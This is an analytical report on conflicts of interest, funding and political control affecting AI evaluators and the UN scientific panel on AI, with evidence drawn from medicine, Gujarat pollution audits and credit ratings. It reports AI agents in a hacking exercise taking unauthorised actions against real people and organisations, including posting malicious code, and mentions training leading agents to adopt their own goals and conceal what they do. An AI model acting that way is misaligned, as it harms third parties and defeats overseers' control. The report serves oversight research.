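The brief shows little sign of leniency. According to the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. An investor in Anthropic might welcome criticism of OpenAI, its main rival, but other developers use similar training methods, so the more serious criticism applies to them too. One critical brief can't show that the panel is free of bias, but it is evidence against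 the simplest version of the allegation, that donors' financial interests make the panel go easy on AI companies.

### How other panels handle declarations

Governments mostly agreed that the AI panel needed protection from technology companies, but did not write rules to provide it. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, explains that governments could not agree on detailed procedures and settled for a vague resolution. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments decides the conflict-of-interest policy. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the panel's policy themselves, even though they have interests of their own to declare.

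They have several models to copy. The table compares the UN panel with three established bodies and the scientific panel that advises the EU AI Office.

| Body | Who can see members' declarations | How it handles ties |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, through a searchable database | Bars current drug-company employees and restricts what other experts with ties may do |
| World Health Organization | Readers, through disclosures ahead of meetings and reports | Assesses each expert's interests before she takes part |
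| IPCC | Only those who review them | A standing committee reviews confidential forms |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Anyone, under the AI Act | Selects experts who are independent of AI providers |
| UN panel on AI | No published declarations as of July 2026 | No published procedure, and company employees may serve |

Tucker and colleagues favour the European Medicines Agency's approach for the UN panel. Public declarations let outsiders find ties that an official missed, and they make studies like Pham-Kanter's possible. One advantage of the IPCC's confidential system is that experts may be franker about their finances if strangers won't read the form. Its committee can still act on what it learns. The experiments on disclosure suggest that somebody with the authority to act may be more useful than a warning to readers. The UN panel could have both public declarations and a committee to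 review them.

The EU's panel has the strictest entry rule of the AI bodies. Under the regulation that set it up, experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models (European Union, 2025). A Google DeepMind employee can therefore sit on the UN panel but not on the EU's.

The difference makes sense because the EU panel has more direct power over companies. It can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and its tasks include advising on which models pose "systemic risk" (European Commission, 2025). That classification brings extra legal duties, so a company has a strong reason to challenge the advice in court.

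In March 2024 the EU's highest court annulled the refusal to approve Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence, because an expert whom the European Medicines Agency had consulted was working on a rival product. The company seeking approval did not have to prove that the expert's advice was wrong. The case shows why a panel should ask experts about ties to companies with competing products, which might make them too harsh rather than too lenient.

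In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties doubts that the EU can manage the remaining conflicts, because AI companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks. The Council is right that employment is only the most visible tie. A professor whose laboratory depends on a Google grant may have more to lose than a former Google engineer, even though she has no industry employer to declare.

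The International AI Safety Report, a separate review of research that Bengio also chairs, relies more on controlling who writes the text. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists France's national AI coordinator, the head of Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure, and Hiroaki Kitano, a Sony executive. AI companies have also commented on drafts, which lets them correct errors, but they don't vote on the conclusions because the independent experts who write the report decide what goes in. This arrangement protects the text better than it protects the choice of advisers, many of whom work for the governments that nominated them.

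### Would strict rules leave enough experts?

The usual objection to strict rules is that the people who know most about a product have often worked with the companies that make it. David Shlaes, a former head of infectious disease research at the drug company Wyeth, made this argument about antibiotics, according to ACSH's *FDA advisory panels* (2014). Few companies develop antibiotics and few academics study their development, so a ban on ties might leave a committee that doesn't understand the trials.

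In 2007, Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant to members of its advisory committees. It removed the cap in 2012 after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill those committees.

A committee member with industry ties could cast better-informed votes than her colleagues while leaning slightly towards the sponsor. Replacing her with someone poorly informed may therefore make the committee's advice worse. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) presents a statistical model intended to measure the skill and bias of FDA committee members separately.

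Experts without ties are easier to find than the objection implies, at least in medicine. In the meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, 72% of members and voting consultants disclosed no conflict, at a time when the FDA readily gave waivers. Neuman, Korenstein and colleagues (2011) looked at 288 members of panels that wrote American and Canadian guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol, where drug companies spend heavily. On government-sponsored panels, 16% of members had conflicts, compared with 69% on the others. Government panels may have chosen more generalists and fewer leading specialists, but they still produced guidelines on the same diseases.

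Experts without industry ties may be harder to find in AI. Companies fund much of the research and employ many of the people who have trained the largest models. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined AI academics at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. A rule excluding anyone with a past industry grant would therefore rule out a large part of the field.

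A rule against current employees of large American technology companies would exclude far fewer people. It would have removed four of the UN panel's 40 members. The UN had thousands of applicants, so it could very likely have found four other qualified people outside those companies, even though many applicants were surely unsuitable and the panel also had to balance regions, disciplines and sexes.

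A panel can also consult experts without letting them decide its conclusions. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, wanted the UN to exclude industry-backed members but still consult companies, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. Executives already have another UN forum, the AI for Good Global Commission, which is separate from the scientific panel. Its members include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia, according to Common Dreams.

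The most detailed compromise, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), predates the UN panel. It recommended a main committee of 15 to 20 experts who did not currently work for a company or government or earn significant consulting fees from one. Former employees could join. Below the committee, four working groups of 15 to 20 experts could each include up to three people with industry ties, and a separate council of company representatives would comment on drafts.

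Morse and colleagues would have kept people with company jobs off the committee that drafts the UN panel's report. The actual panel has no such separation. Its members from large American technology companies, and others with company jobs such as Neznamov, belong to the body that agrees on the final report.

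## How far does the evidence from medicine carry over to AI evaluators?

Researchers have matched thousands of payments to doctors with thousands of the doctors' decisions, but nobody has done this for AI evaluators. The worry that company support sways evaluators therefore rests mostly on the claim that their position is similar to that of doctors. It is similar in several ways, but most of the support evaluators get is unlike the free meals companies give doctors.

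### Judgement, contact and who bears the harm

Payments can only change decisions that leave an expert some choice. The auditors who favoured an imaginary client, for example, were judging cases with no clear answer. AI evaluators also have a lot of choice, even when a test produces a number. In July 2026 the UK institute (AISI) and the US centre (then CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed the attack in one attempt out of ten and reached step 17 on average. The two bodies concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself, if someone directed it and first got it into the network. They also noted that the simulation had no active defenders. Another team could have put more weight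 on the nine failed attempts without getting any fact wrong.

Evaluators deal repeatedly with the same few companies, as doctors do with sales representatives. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite research describing "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of leading AI companies. The two groups share friends and colleagues and often think alike about AI's risks. Thinking alike doesn't always help the companies. An evaluator and an engineer who both fear losing control of AI might judge a model too harshly, or might both overlook more ordinary harms.

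If an evaluator is too lenient, the public bears nearly all of the harm, and the students in the Munich experiment were far more willing to return a favour at a client's expense than at their own. An evaluator has more reason to be careful than the students did, because passing a dangerous model could ruin her reputation, but only if the danger became known and people could trace it to her report.

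### Institutional gifts, teamwork and scores

The prescribing studies measured gifts to the doctors who made the decisions. AI companies mostly give money, computing power and access to institutions, so there is no good reason to expect the 4% or 5% effect of a doctor's meal to carry over. The FDA's user fees are a closer parallel, and the research on them points to rushed decisions rather than favours for companies that paid. Shares and hopes of a job do affect individual testers, and for those incentives the evidence on patent examiners is more relevant than the evidence on doctors' meals.

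Doctors usually prescribe alone, whereas several people design, run and write up an AI evaluation. Colleagues can catch one tester's bias if they don't share it. But if the whole institute needs access to a company's next model, everyone on the team has the same reason to soften their criticism, and adding more people won't correct that bias.

Some tests also have answers that others can check. A program written to exploit a software flaw either works or it doesn't, and anyone with the same model and test can run it again. This is probably the best reason to expect less bias in AI evaluation than in prescribing. However, even an accurate score depends on how evaluators choose to run the test, and they also choose which results to publish.

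*One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. The models' scores vary with the wording of the instructions, and most of the published scores were above the median that the researchers got from a range of plausible wordings. Developers may have reported scores from the wording that worked best during development, without intending to cheat.

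Choosing among versions of a model has a similar effect. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would still beat the average by about two standard deviations of chance error. A company that published only that score would give a false impression of the model's quality, even though the score was real.

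A score that others can check gives little protection if nobody checks it. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight models, the easiest kind for outsiders to test. Only eight include any third-party evaluation.

### Very few companies, each with something only it can give

AI evaluators may depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and prescribing has no real equivalent of this. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe AI models for flaws risk losing access or facing legal threats.

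FDA committee members with ties to several competing companies showed no bias towards the sponsor, perhaps because no single company mattered much to them. The US centre, however, has testing agreements with only five developers, so losing any one of them would leave a large gap in its work. Drug companies also have less leverage than AI developers, because they must submit their products to the FDA to sell them in the US, whereas an American AI developer can release a model that no public body has tested.

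AI evaluators' greatest exposure is to the loss of something large and irreplaceable, and the medical evidence probably understates this danger. The prescribing studies found that small gifts have small effects on average. They don't test the effect of a threatened loss, so this argument rests on incentives. The comparison with medicine gives good reason to think that a conscientious evaluator could favour a company without noticing, but almost no indication of how strong that bias would be.

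### What studies of AI research have found

Researchers have mostly counted the ties between AI companies and academics without checking whether those ties change findings. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language technology and found that 27.65% had at least one author from a company, rising to more than a third in 2024. They left the question of whether these papers reached more favourable conclusions to later research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) shows that papers funded by large technology companies get more citations and tend to cite one another, which is evidence of influence on the field but not of bias in the results.

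*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pools studies of software that looks for broken bones in medical images and compares the results by funder. The software caught 94% of fractures in the four studies with industry funding and 89% in the 11 without it. But it correctly cleared 86% of people without a fracture in the funded studies, compared with 90% in the others. The margins of error overlap on both measures.

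Software that flags more images will catch more fractures but also raise more false alarms, so the funded studies may just have covered products or settings that flagged more images. There is no clear sign of bias, though four studies are too few to rule it out. The studies also tested narrow medical products, and evaluating those is much simpler than deciding whether a general-purpose model is dangerous.

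Research on social media is a useful comparison because academics in that field depend on companies for data, much as AI evaluators depend on AI companies for access. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had an author who had recently worked for, worked with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work.

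The companies may have steered researchers towards studying users' behaviour instead of the companies' products, or they may have funded people who already preferred that subject. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell which, and they did not show that the ties changed any paper's results. If AI evaluation follows the same pattern, company support will affect which dangers evaluators look for more than it will affect what they report about those dangers.

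There is even less evidence on evaluators that depend on company income. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* includes a simulation of an evaluator that earns money from the companies it assesses. Dependence inflated scores slightly in both runs, but two runs of a simulation can't establish much.

### A report that two donors would not have welcomed

Another approach is to look for cases where a public evaluator published something a donor would rather it hadn't. The clearest is the UK institute's August 2026 account of what went wrong in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both contribute to the institute's Alignment Project, and the institute relies on both companies for models with their safety filters switched off.

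AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions and named the models responsible, attributing 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. Some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and these figures are a weak basis for comparing the models.

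The report is good evidence that donations and dependence on access don't always keep an evaluator quiet. The evaluator named both companies within weeks of the incident, when it still needed access to their next models.

The report can't show whether the institute softened anything. It includes several points in the companies' favour: the institute had left internet access open, some of its instructions wrongly made the task look impossible within the rules, and the public could not buy the models in this form. These points seem fair, but both an honest evaluator and one that wanted to spare its donors would include them.

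The institute also could not easily have kept the incident secret. One agent had posted malicious code on a public website, where a volunteer spotted it, and the institute had to contact the people affected. We can't tell from one published report whether the institute has shelved others. The institute planned to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, review the incident. A reviewer with the full records could check whether the report left out anything important, which an ordinary reader can't do.

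### Why bias would be hard to detect

Suppose evaluators without company support reach conclusions that favour the developer 50% of the time, and those with support do so 60% of the time. This would be a serious bias, about as large as the gap between the average FDA committee member and one with ties only to the sponsor. A study would need about 390 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% false-positive rate.

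The number needed rises steeply as the bias gets smaller.

| Favourable conclusions without support | Favourable conclusions with support | Evaluations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 39 |
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 50% | 60% | About 390 |
| 50% | 55% | About 1,570 |

Pham-Kanter had data on almost 16,000 votes. The US centre had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026, and has not published all of them. A study with 40 evaluations in each group could reliably detect only a very large bias. The figures in the table are also optimistic, because they treat every evaluation as independent. Ten reports by the same team on similar models carry less information than ten by different teams.

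Undisclosed ties would make a difference between the two groups harder to detect. Among the social media papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered. If AI evaluations were like this, many in the "independent" group would belong in the group with ties. A true gap of ten percentage points would look like a gap of about six, and the study would need roughly 1,140 evaluations in each group. Disclosure in AI isn't obviously better. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article on AI policy in which five of the 17 authors had undisclosed company ties.

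Tests of AI models are also noisy. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) looks at benchmarks on which one AI model grades another's answers. The typical reported improvement was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, about the size of the measurement error. Only a fifth of the papers stated whether anyone had repeated the evaluation. A small bias could easily go undetected in results like these.

### Tests that could find it

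A more practical study would give outside experts the records of finished evaluations, with the names of the developer and any donors removed, and ask them to write their own conclusions. Researchers could then check whether the published conclusions were more favorable than the experts' conclusions to companies that supported the evaluator.

This takes far fewer evaluations because each one serves as its own comparison. Suppose the blind reviewers disagreed with a fifth of the published conclusions, and the published version was more favourable in three quarters of those disagreements. That is the same ten-point shift, and about 155 evaluations would be enough to detect it. Researchers would have to make the same comparison for companies that gave no support, in case evaluators are generally more lenient than outsiders. Reviewers might also recognise a well-known model from its answers.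 The method would miss any bias in the choice of what to test, since the reviewers would see only results that somebody had decided to produce.

Researchers could also compare an evaluation's results with its conclusions, which requires no confidential records. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* did this for reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, to see whether reviews with industry sponsors drew favourable conclusions from unfavourable results. Readers who aren't told who funded an AI report could likewise check whether its summary is more reassuring than its results.

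For tests with numerical scores, researchers could measure how far an evaluator's scores differ from the developer's own. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) matched 824 scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis with scores that developers reported for the same models on the same 13 benchmarks. It did this for another purpose, but the same method could show whether evaluators with company support agree with developers more often than other evaluators do. Different test settings could explain some of the gaps, so researchers would need to know how each side ran the test.

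An experiment could avoid the shortage of evaluations by asking several hundred professional evaluators to judge the same invented results and telling half of them that the developer had funded their institute. Like the study of auditors, it would measure reactions to an imaginary relationship, but it would be cheap and researchers would not need a company's permission to run it.

### How the White House took control of the US centre

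The medical research is about companies' influence on experts, so it leaves out pressure from governments, which can decide who runs a public evaluator and what it publishes. In 2026 the Trump administration did both at the US centre.

In April, around the time the White House removed Collin Burns as director, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes the invitation, relying on a report by The Information.

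For a few weeks the centre seemed to be gaining influence. It signed agreements with three more developers in May, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Then on 2 June the President issued an order that told other agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

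A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials worried that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They expected the centre to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

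Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in *CAISI Letter* to let the centre publish where possible. He supported the National Security Agency's involvement but argued that open findings help outside researchers and AI companies. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements.

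The pause was not complete, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's report. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, like GLM-5.3, the subject of a later item, and the assessment found it well behind the best American models at hacking. That finding may be accurate, but even accurate assessments will give the public a distorted picture if officials release those of foreign models and hold back those of American ones. Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, so the administration was not simply publishing whatever made China look bad.

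In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The following month, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, according to the version of the AP story that ABC News carried. An informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to check, because there may be no document setting out whether the White House can change or block a finding.

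### Public money and political control

There are reasonable arguments for bringing the centre closer to the President. Elected leaders are responsible for national security, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. Some people also told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more attention and money. But security is a better reason for withholding the details of a test than for withholding its general result. The rules of the testing programme also remain secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary framework, despite reaching an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for them.

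The government funds the centre, so industry money did not cause these problems. Funding an evaluator with taxes instead of company donations would protect it from donors, but officials could still remove its director or hold back its reports.

Political control can give industry another route to influence, because a company that persuades an official to block a report doesn't need to give the evaluator anything. Some critics fear that the centre's findings will be muted to please the technology industry, but there is little evidence that companies were behind the pause in June. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre a week earlier.

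In the summer of 2026, the UK institute published a damaging report on two American companies' models while its American counterpart was under orders to pause. Both are funded mainly with public money, so the source of their funding can't explain the difference. The British government had less at stake, since the companies were foreign and the report did not criticise ministers. But the UK institute is also part of the government, so a future minister could order a similar pause however much public money it received.

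## Which safeguards have been shown to work?

Researchers have tested only a few of the safeguards that reformers recommend for AI evaluators, and only in other fields. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in India that changed who chose and paid the auditors of factory pollution. The next strongest comes from studies of hospitals and medical schools that restricted drug companies' gifts and visits. There is hardly any evidence for or against several familiar rules, including recusal and bans on owning shares.

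The table ranks safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they change behaviour. A low-ranked safeguard may still work, but the evidence for it is weak.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assignment with fixed pay, repeat checks and accuracy bonuses | A randomised experiment | False readings fell by about 80% |
| Restrictions on gifts and sales visits | Comparisons before and after the restrictions | Modest falls in prescribing of promoted drugs, mostly under strict policies |
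| Outside inspection of assessors' work | Comparisons of inspected and uninspected auditors | Inspected auditors reported more problems |
| Public disclosure | Comparisons between states | Small and inconsistent |
| Rotation | Laboratory games | Less bribery in the games, but false reports persisted in a real system that required it |
| Compulsory fees, joint funding or a trust | Individual cases | Unknown |
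| Recusal, cooling-off periods and share bans | Almost none | Unknown |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants, most of them textile factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

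The original system had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

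The researchers moved 233 of the plants, chosen at random, to a new system for two years. Each plant had to accept an auditor assigned by lottery, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

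Towards the end, the colleges also visited plants that had stayed in the old system, without warning their auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

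The new system cut false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some continued, and a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, which stopped plants from choosing or paying their auditors. So the improvement probably came from much the same people reporting differently, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

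About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such experiments, reports a 28% reduction. This result is less certain than the finding on false readings, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate.

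Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the plants that polluted most, and the proportion of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It often threatened to close plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but seldom did so for small violations. More accurate audits therefore changed a plant's behaviour mainly when the regulator was likely to act on them.

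### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't show which safeguard worked, because the researchers introduced the lottery, the central fund and the repeat visits together and had too few plants to test each one separately. They added bonuses for accuracy a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported in the new system then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonuses helped, although something else could have changed at the same time.

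Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Auditors might take higher pay and still invent readings if nobody checked them. Repeat visits alone would have left plants free to look for lenient auditors, and a lottery alone would have left auditors without enough money to do the work. This is plausible, but a government that copies only the lottery has no experimental evidence that it will work.

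Gujarat extended the scheme across the state in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't choose them either, and the regulator pays them a predetermined fee. J-PAL gives no figures on the accuracy of audits since then. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the people checking them might learn to collude over a longer period.

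India adopted national environmental audit rules in August 2025 that also require random selection of auditors. But if an auditor and a government official reach different findings, the official's report normally prevails, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. The rules don't require anyone to publish the audits. Random selection therefore protects the auditor from the company but does little to protect the findings from government influence, which was the more serious problem at the US centre.

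Assigning assessors by lottery requires several qualified assessors and a company that has to accept whichever one is drawn. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms in each year of the experiment. A country with one public AI evaluator cannot hold a lottery, and a developer that shares its models voluntarily can refuse an evaluator. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, roughly three in ten of the plants filed no audit in a given year.

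Repeat checks would be easier to adopt in AI evaluation. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests. Disagreements should be easier to interpret than in Gujarat, because a saved version of a model stays the same between tests, while a factory's emissions change from week to week.

### Hospitals that restricted sales visits

A hospital can also forbid its staff to accept industry payments. Between 2006 and 2012, many American teaching hospitals restricted visits by drug sales representatives. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) covers 19 of these hospitals in five states. It compares 2,126 doctors there with 24,593 similar doctors who faced no restrictions, using 16 million prescriptions in eight drug classes.

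Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug made up 19.3% of a doctor's prescriptions in its class. That share then fell by 1.67 percentage points, or about 9%, relative to the comparison doctors, while the share of unpromoted drugs rose by 0.84 points. The drop is roughly twice the effect of an occasional meal in the studies that followed doctors over time, which makes sense because a restriction can prevent a whole series of visits.

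Strict policies worked much better than partial ones. Eleven of the hospitals limited gifts, kept representatives out of parts of the building and had a way to enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of them, compared with one of the eight hospitals that lacked at least one of these measures. If strictness made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. However, the hospitals chose their own policies, and those with strict policies may also have discouraged contact with industry in other ways.

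*Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* includes a study by Eisenberg and colleagues (2020) of four restrictions at teaching hospitals, covering gifts and meals, speaking and consulting fees, sales visits, and undisclosed industry ties. Opioid prescribing was 8.8% lower with all four in place, but only 3.0% lower with at least three. A ban on sales visits was associated with a 4.7% fall, but this estimate was not statistically significant.

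A conflict-of-interest policy can't do much if the staff don't know about it. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their own institution's policy.

Restrictions can also have drawbacks. According to Psychiatric News (2017), DeJong and Dudley, who had worked on the study of meals, wrote in an editorial that keeping representatives away could be risky if nothing replaced the education they offer about new drugs. The review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* reports that new medicines spread more slowly where hospitals or governments restricted marketing. Slower uptake harms patients when the new drug is better than the old one, and otherwise saves money.

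AI evaluators would lose more information than doctors under a similar ban. A doctor can read about a new drug in a journal, but often only the developer's engineers can explain how an unreleased model's safeguards work. An evaluator could sensibly forbid meals, travel and speaking fees while keeping technical contact, ideally in documented meetings.

### Medical schools with gift policies

Restrictions early in a career may have lasting effects. In *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing of newly marketed psychotropic medications*, King, Essick and colleagues (2013) studied graduates of 14 American medical schools that had limited or banned industry gifts by 2004. They compared what these doctors prescribed in 2008 and 2009, once they had finished training and could prescribe independently, with the prescriptions of doctors who had graduated from the same schools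 before the policy and doctors from 20 schools that adopted a policy only in 2008.

The team chose three heavily marketed new psychiatric drugs, none of them a breakthrough. The table gives the odds that doctors who had trained under a gift policy prescribed each drug over its older alternatives. A figure below 1 means they prescribed less of it.

| New drug | Type | Odds ratio | Plausible range |
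|---|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine | Stimulant | 0.44 | 0.22 to 0.88 |
| Paliperidone | Antipsychotic | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.85 |
| Desvenlafaxine | Antidepressant | 1.54 | 0.79 to 3.03 |

The first two results are statistically significant, and the estimated effects were larger for students who had spent more of their training under a policy. The ranges are wide because few doctors prescribed the drugs. For example, only 102 doctors in the study prescribed paliperidone.

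The result for lisdexamfetamine also depends a good deal on statistical adjustment. Among graduates of the schools with early policies, its share of stimulant prescriptions fell from 7.4% before the policy to 5.9% after it. Among the comparison schools' graduates, it rose from 8.3% to 9.1%. The odds ratio calculated from these raw figures is about 0.71, a much smaller effect than the adjusted ratio of 0.44. For paliperidone, the raw and adjusted figures are almost the same.

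The antidepressant, desvenlafaxine, had the largest odds ratio in the study of meals. If gift policies made doctors resistant to marketing in general, an effect should have been visible in prescriptions for this drug. King and colleagues did not find one, which they attribute largely to unusually high prescribing among the earlier graduates of the comparison schools.

Many of the 14 schools in the study adopted their gift policies because of state laws or military rules, so the results are less likely to reflect a school's own hostility to industry. But the policies ranged from near-total bans to vague guidance, and the schools may have changed their teaching at the same time. The study is reasonable evidence that gift policies can affect later decisions, but weak evidence of how large the effect is.

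### What went wrong with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are the standard example of what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays its own assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to grade them. Kalkar and colleagues explain that if one agency wouldn't award the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another. Investors relied on the grades, and many AAA-rated securities turned out to be backed by risky loans.

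Shopping for ratings inflates them even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a risky security the top grade. If their mistakes are independent, a bank that can consult all three and publish the best result will get the top grade about 49% of the time. Competition makes the inflation worse, because an agency that becomes more careful loses business to the others.

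Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that found signs of this pressure. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Larger downgrades tended to follow when the two teams disagreed more. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

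Reformers mostly let banks keep choosing and paying the credit rating agencies that rated their securities. In 2008 New York's attorney general agreed with the agencies that banks would pay them upfront. An agency could then collect a fee even if the bank disliked its rating, but the bank still decided which agency to hire next. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign agencies to new securities, which would have been much closer to the Gujarat reform. Congress replaced this with a requirement to study the idea, and regulators never put it into practice.

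The Dodd-Frank Act tightened supervision of credit rating agencies and exposed them to more legal risk. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that corporate bond ratings became lower afterwards but no more accurate. The agencies gave more false warnings and investors learned less from their downgrades, apparently because the agencies had become more anxious to avoid blame.

An AI evaluator that feared punishment only for missing a danger might likewise call too many models dangerous. The Gujarat bonuses avoided this problem by rewarding auditors whose readings matched an independent measurement, whether that measurement was high or low. This is harder to do for dangerous abilities in AI models, because there is often no equally reliable measurement to compare with.

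### Taking industry money at a distance

Some institutions accept money from an industry but limit the influence companies can gain by paying. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals and required listed companies, and later brokers, to fund it through fees. The board can take legal action against a company that doesn't pay, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees its budget. As with the fees for drug reviews, no company can cut its contribution in response to an unwelcome finding.

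There is some evidence that the board's inspections improve audits. Several governments, including China's, long prevented it from inspecting auditors on their territory, which allowed Lamoreaux (2016) to compare foreign auditors that it could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This finding supports outside inspection, but the study didn't test whether compulsory fees make inspectors more independent than taxes would. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the reform added supervision without removing the original conflict of interest.

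The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution harms health. One committee oversees the research and a separate one reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors.

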